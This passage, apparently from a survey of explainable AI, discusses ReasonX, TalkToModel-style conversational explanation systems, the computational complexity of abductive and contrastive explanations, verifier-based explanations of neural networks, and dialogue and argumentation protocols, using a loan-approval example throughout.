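With employment fixed, B needs a guarantor. The "no answer" also confirms that B's abductive explanation (no long employment and no guarantor) forces the rejection. ReasonX's own explanation, in the first row, is B's whole path, which includes two features that aren't needed to force the rejection. State and colleagues chose not to shorten such paths, partly because a minimal explanation may stop being minimal when the user adds another constraint.

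The user can also leave some of *F*'s features open. If she doesn't know whether B has collateral, and employment stays fixed, ReasonX returns two answers. B needs only a guarantor if there is already collateral, and needs both a guarantor and collateral otherwise.

ReasonX minimises the distance separately for each pair of paths, so some of its answers may be further away than others. For applicant A, it would return three rejected applicants, at distances 1, 2 and 2, and the user would have to pick the nearest. For each pair, it also returns only one set of values for the yes-or-no features, even if others are equally close.

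Because answers are themselves constraints, a user can check whether advice still works when the model changes. State and colleagues trained two trees to predict who earns more than $50,000, each on a different half of a census dataset. For one person, the nearest change that reversed the first tree's prediction was a capital gain of 5,095.51. The second tree required a gain of more than 5,119, so following the first tree's advice exactly would not have reversed the second tree's prediction.

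### Surrogate trees and the evidence for ReasonX

ReasonX can explain other kinds of model only through a *surrogate*, a decision tree trained to imitate the model, either everywhere or near one instance. Its guarantees then apply to the surrogate. To check an answer against the original model, ReasonX can draw 10,000 points from the region the answer describes and count how often the model gives the predicted class. This works only if the answer gives a value for every categorical feature and bounds for every numerical one.

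In one test, a surrogate with three levels of questions agreed with the original model, a large tree ensemble, on 92.1 per cent of held-out census records. State and colleagues found that ReasonX's contrastive examples from this surrogate were much closer to the original instances than DiCE's, at an average distance of 0.065 against 0.82 to 1.04. With race and sex held fixed, ReasonX took about 0.05 seconds, while DiCE took between 1.0 and 1.7. However, ReasonX's examples change the surrogate's prediction and may not change the original model's. DiCE also found an example for all 100 test cases, while ReasonX found one for 96.

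A missing answer is also harder to interpret when the tree is a surrogate. On a German credit dataset, local surrogates agreed with the original model 95.2 per cent of the time, yet ReasonX found a contrastive rule for only 65 per cent of applicants. State and colleagues suggest that some surrogates were trained on samples so close to the applicant that none had the other decision. A user who saw "no answer" might wrongly conclude that nothing could change the outcome.

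State and colleagues did not test ReasonX with users, and its current interface is meant for developers. They plan to add a natural-language layer, and their paper ends with an invented conversation showing how it might work.

### Translating questions into a fixed grammar

TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, already takes questions in ordinary English. A language model *parses* each question, meaning that it translates the question into an expression of a fixed grammar, and a separate program executes the expression. In a simplified version of its notation, "Would B get the loan with a guarantor?" becomes

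predict(change(filter(applicants, name = B), guarantor = yes)).

Executing this request selects B's record, sets *x*₄ to 1 and runs the lender's model on the modified record. The model's output is an approval. The language model plays no part in this computation.

Many questions make sense only in context. *Explainability Assistant* (2026), which describes a later system for energy forecasting, gives the example of a user who asks to see record 38 and then types "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The correct parse is predict_one(id=38) followed by cfes_one(id=38), which looks for counterfactuals. TalkToModel handles such references with operations that retrieve the last filter or request from the conversation.

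To set up TalkToModel for a new dataset, a program puts the dataset's feature names into the grammar and into prewritten question templates. The language model then trains on the resulting pairs of questions and parses, typically 20,000 to 40,000 of them. During parsing, *guided decoding* gives zero probability to any next word or symbol that the grammar doesn't allow, so every parse is grammatical.

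The best parser that Slack and colleagues tested produced exactly the right expression for 63.5 to 76.8 per cent of questions, depending on the dataset. Its accuracy fell to between 24.1 and 51.2 per cent on questions whose correct parse combined operations in a way that the training data did not.

A study with 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. Of the questions they answered, the healthcare workers got 91.8 per cent right with TalkToModel and 66.1 per cent with the dashboard. The median time per question across the study was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard.

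*CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,179 questions about language models, each paired with its correct parse, and covers 31 operations. Another 112 pairs are for testing. Guided decoding with Llama 3 70B, the largest model tested, parsed 83.19 per cent of the test questions exactly. A second method, which chose the operation and then filled in its details without enforcing the grammar, scored 68.14 per cent. Checking its output against the operation's template and the user's own words raised its score to 93.81 per cent. But CoXQL has no questions that combine several operations, the kind on which TalkToModel's parser did worst. It is also limited to English, a gap that *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing* (2025) addresses.

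These parses are less precise than the explanation queries of FOIL or ExplAIner, because most operations specify a procedure but not the conditions its result must satisfy. If a user asks TalkToModel why a model made a prediction, it computes feature scores with several methods, including a version of SHAP. It then reports the scores from the method whose top-ranked features affect the prediction most when slightly altered. *GLARE* (2026) comes closer to a logical query language. It uses a language model to translate questions about image classifiers into database queries over necessary and sufficient conditions.

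### Language models that call functions

Newer systems often replace the trained parser with a general language model that can call functions. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an 8-billion-parameter model descriptions of eleven functions, such as one that explains a prediction and one that finds changes leading to a chosen outcome. The model picks a function, takes its arguments from the conversation, asks the user for any that are missing, and puts the result into words.

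Nguyen and colleagues connected SimXAI to TalkToModel's existing explanation methods and had 30 lay participants use both this version and the original TalkToModel. Participants answered 92.1 per cent of questions correctly with SimXAI and 59.0 per cent with the original, and 80 per cent preferred SimXAI. The original scored much higher in Slack and colleagues' study, but the two scores aren't comparable because Slack and colleagues left out questions that participants gave up on, while Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included some that take several turns to answer.

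SimXAI chose the right function for 86 to 96 per cent of requests in four tests, three of which had 40 requests or fewer. Unlike CoXQL's scores, these don't count errors in the function's arguments, so if a user asked about B and the model called the right function on A, the result would still count as correct.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

Guided decoding doesn't prevent this kind of error, since a request about the wrong applicant is still grammatical. Nguyen and colleagues show a conversation in which TalkToModel mistakes what "it" refers to and so gives a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that guided decoding sometimes inserted a particular explanation method when the user had named none. None of their models parsed "Top 3 important features for id 3!" entirely correctly with any parsing method.

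Template checks catch some of these errors, especially in numbers and record identifiers. SimXAI's clarifying questions help only when an argument is missing, because a wrong applicant still counts as a valid argument. TalkToModel's replies repeat the conditions of the parsed request, such as "age greater than 30", so an attentive user may notice a mistake.

Another option is to have the language model try again until its answer satisfies the user, as in ECHO, a 2025 system. Nguyen and colleagues object that a wrong answer may satisfy the user if it is plausible. Someone who asks why the lender rejected B usually can't tell whether the answer is correct.

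### Questions that the grammar can't express

Slack and colleagues checked TalkToModel's grammar against 31 typical questions drawn from interviews with designers of AI products, and found it could express 30. But users also attach conditions to their questions. TalkToModel's counterfactual operation takes a group of records, the number of answers to return and a target class, and SimXAI's equivalent takes an instance and a target label. Neither has an argument for "employment cannot change". If the parser drops that condition, the system may tell B to get long employment, which would reverse the rejection but which B can't do. Asking for several counterfactuals might also return the one with the guarantor, but B would have to pick it out.

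Nguyen and colleagues propose adding a function when none fits the request, but a developer must first notice the gap. Until then, SimXAI's language model may generate an answer by itself, without calling a function or running any computation on the lender's model. ReasonX can already represent B's condition, so it would be a better target for translation, although the translator would still have to identify the condition in B's words.

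### Answers that change in the retelling

A correct result can also become false when a language model rewords it. In the session above, with employment fixed, only a guarantor would reverse B's rejection. If the reply leaves out that condition and says "only a guarantor would help", it is false because long employment would also help. "A guarantor will get you the loan" is also wrong because it omits that B must keep the collateral.

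TalkToModel inserts results into fixed sentence templates. SimXAI rewords them freely to make the conversation more natural, which can misstate the results, so Nguyen and colleagues compared its replies with the output of the functions on 71 questions. The output fully supported 93.6 per cent of replies in one subject area and 91.5 per cent in the other.

They also tried a language model as the judge. It agreed with the human verdict about 90 per cent of the time, which they consider promising. But a judge that approved every reply would have agreed slightly more often, because so few replies were faulty. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show that the automated judge can detect unsupported claims.

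Nguyen and colleagues stress that even a perfect score would mean only that the reply matches the function's output, which may be incomplete or misleading about the model. Users can also draw conclusions that an accurate reply doesn't support, and *Explanation Navigator* (2026) adds guidance to the conversation to correct these misinterpretations.

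## How hard explanations are to compute for different kinds of model

Even a correctly translated question still needs an answer, and how long that takes depends on the lender's model. Barceló and colleagues studied this for three kinds of model:

- A *free binary decision diagram* is like a decision tree whose branches can merge, provided that no path tests a feature twice. Every decision tree is also a free diagram.
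- A *perceptron* adds up the weights of the features that are present and approves if the total reaches a threshold.
- A *multilayer network* passes the features through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU.

The lending rule can take any of these forms. As a perceptron, it approves exactly when 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ ≥ 5.

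| Task | Trees and free diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that given values force the prediction | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimum abductive explanation | NP-complete | polynomial | complete for the second level |
| Find the smallest change that reverses the prediction | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Count the approved completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

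For the two search tasks, the classes describe the yes-or-no question "Is there one with at most *k* features?" The class #P contains problems of counting the solutions of an NP problem, and most researchers believe it is harder than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### Where the difficulty arises

On a perceptron, finding a minimum explanation takes little more than sorting the features by the points they guarantee. To force A's approval, the fixed values must keep the total at 5 or more even if every open feature is absent. Fixing income guarantees 3 points, employment 2, and collateral and the guarantor 1 each. The algorithm fixes the features that guarantee the most points first. Income and employment together guarantee 5, so {*x*₁, *x*₂} is a minimum explanation. This works because a feature guarantees the same number of points whatever else is fixed, so replacing it with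 one that guarantees more never lowers the guaranteed total.

On a decision tree, how much fixing a feature helps depends on which others are already fixed. An abductive explanation of A's approval has to rule out every rejecting leaf, and a feature's value rules out a leaf if the path to that leaf requires the opposite value. The lending tree has three rejecting leaves, and A differs from them in {*x*₁}, {*x*₂, *x*₃} and {*x*₂, *x*₄}. These sets are A's contrastive explanations, so they can be found in one pass over the leaves. But a minimum abductive explanation is a smallest set containing at least one feature from each of them, and finding such a smallest hitting set is hard.

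Barceló and colleagues prove this by encoding another hard problem in a tree. Suppose a company wants to stock as few depots as possible, but every unstocked depot needs a stocked supplier. Depot 1 can supply depots 2 and 3, and depot 3 can supply depot 4. This is the dominating set problem, which is NP-complete even when the supply links never form a loop.

The tree has one feature for each depot and tests depots 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order. At the first depot with value 0, it approves only if one of that depot's suppliers has value 1. It also approves if every depot has value 1. The instance to explain is (1,1,1,1), which differs from the rejecting leaves in {*x*₃, *x*₄}, {*x*₁, *x*₃}, {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₁}. Each of these sets contains one depot and its suppliers. A set of values therefore forces approval exactly when stocking the corresponding depots would solve the stocking problem,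 and the minimum explanations are {*x*₁, *x*₃} and {*x*₁, *x*₄}. A fast method for finding minimum explanations would also solve every stocking problem of this kind quickly.

Any one candidate is easy to check on a tree, but there are many candidates. With 60 features, there are about 75 billion sets of ten.

Even checking an explanation is hard for a neural network. A ReLU unit can compute "not *x*" as max(0, 1 − *x*), and it can compute "and" for *m* inputs by adding them, subtracting *m* − 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. Networks can therefore reproduce any logical formula. Checking whether such a network approves every instance means checking whether the formula is always true, which is coNP-complete. Finding a minimum explanation combines this check with a search over sets, so it belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

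### Are trees more interpretable than perceptrons?

Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given task if the task is in a strictly lower complexity class for the first. By this standard, trees are more interpretable than multilayer networks for all four tasks, and perceptrons are more interpretable than multilayer networks for every task except counting. Finding a minimum explanation is easier for perceptrons than for trees, but counting completions is harder. A claim that trees or perceptrons are more interpretable therefore has to specify the task. Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as the right definition of interpretability, and most other definitions involve human judgement.

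How hard it is to count for perceptrons also depends on the weights. One can count the lending perceptron's approvals by tabulating how many combinations of features give each total. Two combinations give a total of 5, two give 6 and one gives 7, so the lender approves five applicants. If the weights are small whole numbers, the table stays short and counting takes polynomial time. If the weights have twenty digits, there may be as many totals as combinations. Even then, a fast algorithm can approximate the count as closely as the user likes. For networks, counting is #P-complete even with small weights, and under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists.

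However, these results measure running time relative to the size of the model, so a computation that is fast for a decision tree of a given size is little help if the tree that represents the lender's rule is enormous. Arenas and colleagues point out that no polynomial-time method can convert every perceptron into a decision tree unless P = NP.

The table also treats all multilayer networks alike, because the hardness proofs need only a few layers. To compare shallow and deep networks, Barceló and colleagues used *parameterized complexity*, which treats the number of features to change as a separate, usually small, quantity. If a further unproved assumption holds and the weights have few digits, finding the smallest change is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

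### Deleting one feature at a time

A minimal explanation often takes much less computation to find than a minimum one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) describes the usual algorithm, which starts with all the instance's values and tries to remove each feature once. It drops the feature if the remaining values still force the prediction, and keeps it otherwise. The table shows two runs for applicant A. In each call, a program checks whether the remaining values force approval.

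| Call | Trying *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄ | Trying *x*₄, *x*₃, *x*₂, *x*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {*x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄}: no, keep *x*₁ | {*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃}: yes, drop *x*₄ |
| 2 | {*x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄}: yes, drop *x*₂ | {*x*₁, *x*₂}: yes, drop *x*₃ |
| 3 | {*x*₁, *x*₄}: no, keep *x*₃ | {*x*₁}: no, keep *x*₂ |
| 4 | {*x*₁, *x*₃}: no, keep *x*₄ | {*x*₂}: no, keep *x*₁ |
| Result | {*x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄} | {*x*₁, *x*₂} |

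Each run makes four calls, one per feature. One call per feature is enough because a value that was needed when more values were fixed is still needed when fewer are. On trees and perceptrons, each call takes polynomial time, so the whole run does too. On a network, each call solves a coNP problem.

Only the second run found the minimum explanation. Trying every order would take 24 runs for the lending rule, but 60 features have about 8 × 10⁸¹ orders. Bassan and colleagues also show that one prediction from *n* features can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√*n* minimal explanations. For example, if a lender approved anyone with at least 30 of 60 features, an applicant with all 60 would have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ minimal explanations. Even with that many, any run finds a minimum explanation, because they all have 30 features. The problem is hard when the lengths differ and there is no quick way to tell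 which features to try first.

Checking whether a feature is necessary is easier. Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can reverse the prediction, so with yes-or-no features a single run of the model is enough to check, even for a network. Checking that a feature is irrelevant is coNP-complete for free diagrams and perceptrons, and harder still for networks. On an ordinary decision tree, comparing the instance with each leaf reveals all the contrastive explanations, and a feature that appears in none of them is irrelevant. Bassan and colleagues describe the hardness as applying to decision trees too, but the hard cases need merging branches, which ordinary trees lack and which can fit exponentially many paths into a small diagram.

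### Explaining one prediction or the whole model

A global sufficient reason has to work for every instance, which seems like a harder requirement to meet. Bassan and colleagues found that the smallest one is nevertheless easier to find for some models:

| Model | Smallest sufficient reason for one prediction | Smallest sufficient reason for all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | NP-complete | polynomial |
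| Perceptrons | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | complete for the second level | coNP-complete |

The only minimal global sufficient reason is the set of all features that ever affect the output. The order of deletion therefore doesn't matter, and the minimal reason is also the smallest. On a tree, one can check a candidate by comparing pairs of leaves with different outputs. On a network, the task takes one verifier call per feature.

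Perceptrons are harder to explain globally because it can be hard to tell whether a feature ever matters. In the lending perceptron, collateral has a weight of 1, so it affects the decision only when the other features total exactly 4. Income and a guarantor together total 4, so collateral matters. With many features and weights with many digits, finding such a combination is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. For a single applicant, the other features have known values, so no search is needed.

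### Explanations that allow exceptions

Checking a δ-sufficient reason requires computing the share of completions that have the same prediction. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard for perceptrons and neural networks, but easy for trees if all instances are equally likely. Even in that case, finding a minimal δ-sufficient reason for a tree is NP-hard, according to a 2022 result by Arenas and colleagues that Bassan and colleagues discuss in *Unifying Formal Explanations*.

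Deletion also becomes unreliable, because a set can now miss the threshold while a smaller one meets it. For example, with a threshold of 0.6 for B's rejection, the algorithm might try to remove *x*₄, *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₁ in that order. Removing *x*₄ lowers the probability of rejection to 1/2, so *x*₄ stays, and *x*₂ stays for the same reason. The algorithm then drops the other two features and returns {*x*₂, *x*₄}, although the empty set also qualifies. A second pass would find the empty set, but on other models even repeated passes can miss a smaller set that qualifies.

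Bassan and colleagues trace the difficulty to the *value function*, which assigns each set of features the probability that has to reach the explanation's threshold δ. Deletion works if this function is *monotone*, meaning that adding a feature never lowers the value. The probability for a single applicant isn't monotone, since fixing B's verified income makes rejection less likely, but the average over all applicants, which defines a global δ-sufficient reason, is.

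This average is the probability that two random applicants who match on the chosen features get the same decision. For the lending rule, it is about 0.57 with no features, 0.77 with income, and 0.91 with income and employment. If a fraction *p* of a group is approved, two random members get the same decision with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This function curves upwards, so splitting the group by another feature never lowers the average. Knowing income makes decisions easier to predict on average, even though it makes B's rejection harder to predict.

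Deletion therefore finds a minimal global δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time whenever the average is quick to compute. This is the case for decision trees with independent features, and for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, if a fixed set of records defines the probabilities. Finding a minimal δ-sufficient reason for a single prediction of a neural network or tree ensemble remains NP-hard even with such a dataset. Each value is still easy to compute, so the difficulty lies in the search.

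A related property affects how well an algorithm can approximate the minimum. A value function is *submodular* if each feature adds less value as the set grows. Bassan and colleagues prove that the value function for global contrastive reasons is submodular when features are independent. An algorithm can then start with no features and repeatedly add the one that raises the value most. The resulting set is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of records.

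Global sufficient reasons have the opposite property, called *supermodularity*. In the lending rule, employment adds 0.07 to the average on its own but 0.14 once income is fixed. The procedure still has a weaker guarantee in this case. For a single prediction, however, no polynomial-time algorithm can stay within any bounded factor of the minimum unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one record.

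These approximation guarantees require the features to be independent. A lender's features are not independent if it records guarantors only alongside collateral. An explanation based on past records also may not hold for applicants unlike those in the records.

### The cost of Shapley scores

The Shapley formula sums over every set of features, but one can compute the scores for a decision tree without listing every set. The tree's output is a sum over its positive leaves, counting 1 for the leaf that an instance reaches and 0 for the others. Shapley scores add up in the same way, so one can compute them leaf by leaf. If all instances are equally likely, the chance of reaching a leaf depends only on how many of the feature values it requires are fixed and whether any fixed value contradicts them. Sets of features that match in both respects can share one calculation, so the whole computation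 takes polynomial time.

For A's income, the leaf (1,1,⊥,⊥) contributes 72/192 and the leaf (1,0,1,1) contributes 11/192, for a total of 83/192, the same score as the full formula. A 2021 paper by Arenas, Barceló, Bertossi and Monet, cited by Bassan and colleagues, establishes tractability for deterministic and decomposable circuits, which include d-DNNF circuits.

Exact scores are intractable for perceptrons because they can be used to count approvals. A's scores add up to 11/16, which is 1 minus the average output, so the average is 5/16 and five of the sixteen applicants are approved. Computing the scores quickly would therefore make it possible to count approvals quickly, and counting them is #P-complete for perceptrons even with no feature fixed. The same argument applies to networks. Exact Shapley scores are thus hard to compute for a perceptron with long weights, even though a minimum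 abductive explanation is easy to find.

### How large a model can programs explain?

These complexity results describe the worst case. The depot tree was designed to be difficult, and a lender's tree may not resemble it. Barceló and colleagues recommend a more refined analysis to identify what makes models hard to explain in practice.

Results for trees support the objection. Finding a minimum explanation is NP-complete, yet the 2023 SAT-based program described earlier took on the order of seconds for trees with thousands of nodes. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2025) offers some support even at the second level of the hierarchy, describing the basic yes-or-no problems there as hard but within range of modern solvers. However, it studies explanations drawn from logical knowledge bases, not explanations of learned models.

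Neural networks are the main evidence that explanations can be hard to compute. Programs usually explain their predictions by deletion, using a *verifier* that tries to prove that the prediction can't change or to find an input for which it does. VeriX, a widely used program of this kind, makes one verifier call per feature. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, a 2025 paper, compared its method with VeriX on handwritten digits resized to between 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 pixels, so VeriX had to make 100 to 2,500 calls per image. The network had only two hidden layers of 50 units.

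These programs also make the problem easier by letting each open feature move only a limited distance, ε, from its original value. An explanation of an image might fix some pixels and guarantee the prediction only for slight changes in the brightness of the others. This guarantee is weaker than that of an abductive explanation, which covers every value the open pixels could take.

Several groups have reduced the time needed to compute explanations. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) replaces ordinary deletion with a method that starts from a simplified network and refines it when necessary. This reduced computation time by 41 per cent on handwritten digits, 36 per cent on small colour photographs and 56 per cent on traffic signs. Its comparison of explanation sizes used time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds for the three datasets in that order.

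On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time before reaching an answer. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that explanations with a proof of minimality are hard to compute for networks with more than tens of ReLU units or with many input features. A verifier may have to treat positive and negative inputs to a unit as separate cases, and each such split can double the work.

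They illustrate the consequences with a small breast-cancer classifier with nine features. Ordinary deletion finds that features 1 to 5 and feature 8 can vary together without changing the prediction. It finds a counterexample for feature 6, but the verifier times out on features 7 and 9. Ordinary deletion then adds both to the explanation, which becomes {6, 7, 9}, although both may be unnecessary.

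De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban instead label feature 7 "unknown" and let it keep varying while they test the rest. Because feature 7 can also vary, the verifier finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. The result is longer but separates three features with known counterexamples from one that the verifier couldn't decide. They applied this approach to a digit classifier with roughly 230,000 ReLU units. The standard explanation of one image covered much of the picture, while the pixels with known counterexamples covered a small part and indicated a recognisable change into another digit.

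Deletion is also hard to run in parallel. A's approval still holds if the program drops either employment or collateral, but not if it drops both, so the program can't test each feature separately and then drop all those that passed. The order of the tests matters too. It is better to try unimportant features first, but that requires knowing in advance which features are unimportant, which is what the explanation is meant to show.

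*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing an order by replacing the network with linear bounds on its output. Within these bounds each feature has a fixed worst-case effect and the effects add up, as in a perceptron. In the lending perceptron, A's total is 7, 2 above the threshold. Losing collateral and the guarantor would lower the total by 2 at most, so the program can drop both in one step. Losing employment and collateral could lower it by 3, so the program can't drop that pair.

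For a real network, the bounds may overstate how much a feature can change the output. The explanation still guarantees the prediction within the permitted distances, but it may include unnecessary features. Boumazouza and colleagues estimate the excess by searching for inputs that change the prediction and, if necessary, running an exact verifier on the remaining features. They report smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX. They also say they are the first to produce explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet, a deep image classifier, on small colour photographs, where they describe exact methods as intractable.

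## Explanation as a dialogue and as an exchange of arguments

An explanation may not satisfy the officer who asked for it, even if a program has proved it correct for the model. She may not understand part of it, or she may know something that contradicts it, for example that B has a guarantor but the office lost the form. Dialogue models let her present that evidence, which model reconciliation did not. They define which moves each party may make, which replies each move allows and when the exchange ends.

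### Explaining and arguing

The philosopher Douglas Walton divides an explanation dialogue into an opening, an explanation stage and a closing stage. In *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (Walton, 2011), an explanation succeeds if it transfers understanding to the person who asked for it. To test this, the parties shift to an *examination dialogue*, in which one questions the other to find out what they know.

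*Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) distinguishes explaining from arguing. An argument is meant to convince someone of a statement that is in doubt, while an explanation helps someone understand a statement both parties accept. The paper's dialogue system has five moves for arguing (claim, argue, challenge, concede and retract) and five for explaining (request an explanation, give one, admit that one can't, say that one has understood, and say that one hasn't). It also records each party's *commitments*, the statements the party has put forward or conceded and not retracted.

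The officer accepts that the lender rejected B, so she may request an explanation. If the lender answers that B has no guarantor, she can claim that B has one. If the lender challenges her claim, she must either retract it or argue for it, which she can do from her signed copy of the form. Nobody may hold inconsistent commitments, so the lender has to retract "B has no guarantor" before it can concede her claim.

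A question such as "Why does B have no guarantor?" could be a request for an explanation or a demand for proof. Bex and Walton would have the officer clarify which she means, because the two kinds of answer have to meet different standards. In one example, a bank manager asks Smith for a credit reference, and Smith names his friend Jones. When the manager asks how he can trust Jones, Smith vouches for Jones. This fails as an argument because trust in each man depends on trust in the other. But a circular explanation can be sound if the process it describes is circular. Their example is a diabetic whose weight gain raises insulin, which increases eating, which adds more weight.

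Under one of their rules, a party may explain a statement only if the other party doesn't already have an *explanation scheme* for it, a general account of how events of that kind usually unfold. This rule is hard for a lender to follow because the lender still has to guess what the officer knows.

### Keeping a list of what the user hasn't understood

*Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) turns Walton's model into a formal protocol and adds a list of the statements the user has asked about but not yet said she understands. For B's rejection, the list could change as follows.

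| Move | On the list afterwards |
|---|---|
| The lender states that it rejected B | nothing |
| The officer requests an explanation | the rejection |
| The lender cites the lack of long employment and of a guarantor | the rejection |
| She doesn't follow the point about employment and requests an explanation of it | the rejection, the employment |
| The lender replies that B has worked for three years and the threshold is five | the rejection, the employment |
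| She says that she understands the point about employment | the rejection |
| She says that she understands the rejection | nothing |

The dialogue succeeds if the list is empty at the end. (Read literally, a rule against replying to one's own moves would block the officer's second request, but the protocol explicitly permits it.) An explanation may not use any statement still on the list, so the lender can't explain B's employment status by citing the rejection. This restriction prevents circular exchanges, but it also excludes sound circular explanations, like the one about the diabetic, if the user asks about each step.

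Arioua and Croitoru prove that every dialogue ends if each statement has finitely many explanations and each explanation is finite. The protocol's records grow only polynomially with the explainer's stock of explanations. An empty list shows only that the officer said she understood. Arioua and Croitoru concede that nobody can be certain she did, and mention Walton's examination dialogue as an alternative test.

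### A protocol derived from transcripts

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) objected that such models were idealised and untested against real conversations. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from 20 transcripts.

| Source | Dialogues | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews in which the same journalist asks the questions | 88 | 2 |
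| Interviews in which the same person gives the explanations | 30 | 3 |
| Chatbot conversations in which the chatbot explains | 68 | 4 |
| Chatbot conversations in which the human explains | 17 | 1 |
| Public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit | 50 | 5 |
| US Supreme Court hearings | 145 | 5 |

The protocol was built from patterns found by labelling each passage by hand with one of 17 codes, such as "why question", "counter argument" or "explainee acknowledges explanation". A dialogue may open with a question, an explanation or an argument. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks for clarification. After an explanation, the other party can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument inside the explanation dialogue, with its own moves for accepting a point, countering it and explaining further. When the argument ends, the parties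 return to the explanation. The explanation dialogue can end after an explanation or an acknowledgement.

Arguments were common between humans, except on Reddit, but rare in the chatbot conversations. Madumal and colleagues found no separate examination stage like Walton's. People simply acknowledged explanations, and in every source except Reddit the dialogue most often ended with an explanation rather than an acknowledgement. Madumal and colleagues couldn't observe commitments in the transcripts, so the protocol leaves them out and doesn't require a lender that loses an argument to withdraw what it said.

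In a test of the protocol, 14 people played *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes, with help from a software agent that predicted the opponent's plans from the opponent's gaze and moves. Unknown to the players, a person in another room wrote the agent's messages. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, parts of the dialogue overlapped in ways that the protocol doesn't allow. For instance, one player asked a follow-up question and then started an argument before the question had been dealt with. Because the hidden writer was following the protocol, only the players could depart from it. The test also didn't measure whether the players understood the explanations.

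### Arguments with numerical strengths

These protocols allow the officer to object but don't determine whether her objection should change anyone's mind. *Argumentation frameworks* address this by representing arguments as points in a graph and the relations between them as arrows. In the original version, an arrow means that one argument attacks another. A *bipolar* framework also has arrows for support.

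A *quantitative* framework gives each argument a *base score*, here between 0 and 1, for how convincing it is before anyone considers the others. A further rule calculates its final strength. In the rule called DF-QuAD, attackers with strengths *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ have the combined strength 1 − (1 − *v*₁)…(1 − *v*ₖ), which is 0 if there are none, and supporters combine in the same way. Let *τ* be the argument's base score, *s*⁻ the combined strength of its attackers and *s*⁺ that of its supporters. Its final strength is

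- *τ* − *τ*(*s*⁻ − *s*⁺) if the attackers are at least as strong as the supporters;
- *τ* + (1 − *τ*)(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻) if the supporters are stronger.

A party's *stance* on a claim is positive if the claim's strength is above 0.5, negative if below 0.5 and neutral if exactly 0.5.

Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, use such frameworks to describe a disagreement between a machine and a human. Each has a private quantitative framework about the same claim. Together they build a shared framework, which has arrows but no scores and starts with only the claim. They take turns, beginning with the machine, and each may add arrows from its private framework to the shared one but can't withdraw them. The other party must copy any new arrow and argument into its own framework, but chooses the base score for an argument it didn't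 know. Both reveal their stances on the claim and keep their scores private. The conflict is *resolved* once their stances are the same.

### An exchange about applicant B

Let the claim be "B should get the loan". The machine and the officer start with these arguments:

| Argument | Machine: base score, strength | Officer: base score, strength |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.66 |
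| "B has no guarantor", which attacks the claim | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.08 |
| "B has collateral", which supports the claim | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| "There is a signed copy of the guarantor's form", which attacks "B has no guarantor" | unknown to it | 0.9, 0.9 |

For the machine, the attack is stronger than the support by 0.4, so the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. For the officer, the signed copy reduces the strength of "B has no guarantor" to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The collateral then outweighs it by 0.32, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66, and the officer's stance conflicts with the machine's.

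On the first turn, the machine adds "B has no guarantor" and its attack on the claim. The officer already has both, so nothing changes. On the second turn, she adds the signed copy and its attack, and the result depends on the base score that the machine gives to the copy:

| Machine's base score for the signed copy | Strength of the claim for the machine | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | unresolved |
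| 0.25 | 0.4 | unresolved |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | unresolved |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | resolved |
| 1 | 0.7 | resolved |

At 0.5 the machine's stance is neutral, which still differs from the officer's. At 0.75 both stances are positive, so the conflict counts as resolved even though the strengths are 0.6 and 0.66. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off separates values as close as 0.49 and 0.51.

The machine couldn't have answered the signed copy with a new counterargument, such as that the guarantor had since withdrawn. Under the definitions, a private framework gains only what someone adds to the shared one. A party can therefore rebut an objection only if its own framework contained both the objection and the rebuttal from the start. This is a serious limit when the reason for talking to the officer is that she may have information the machine lacks.

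### What the shared framework guarantees

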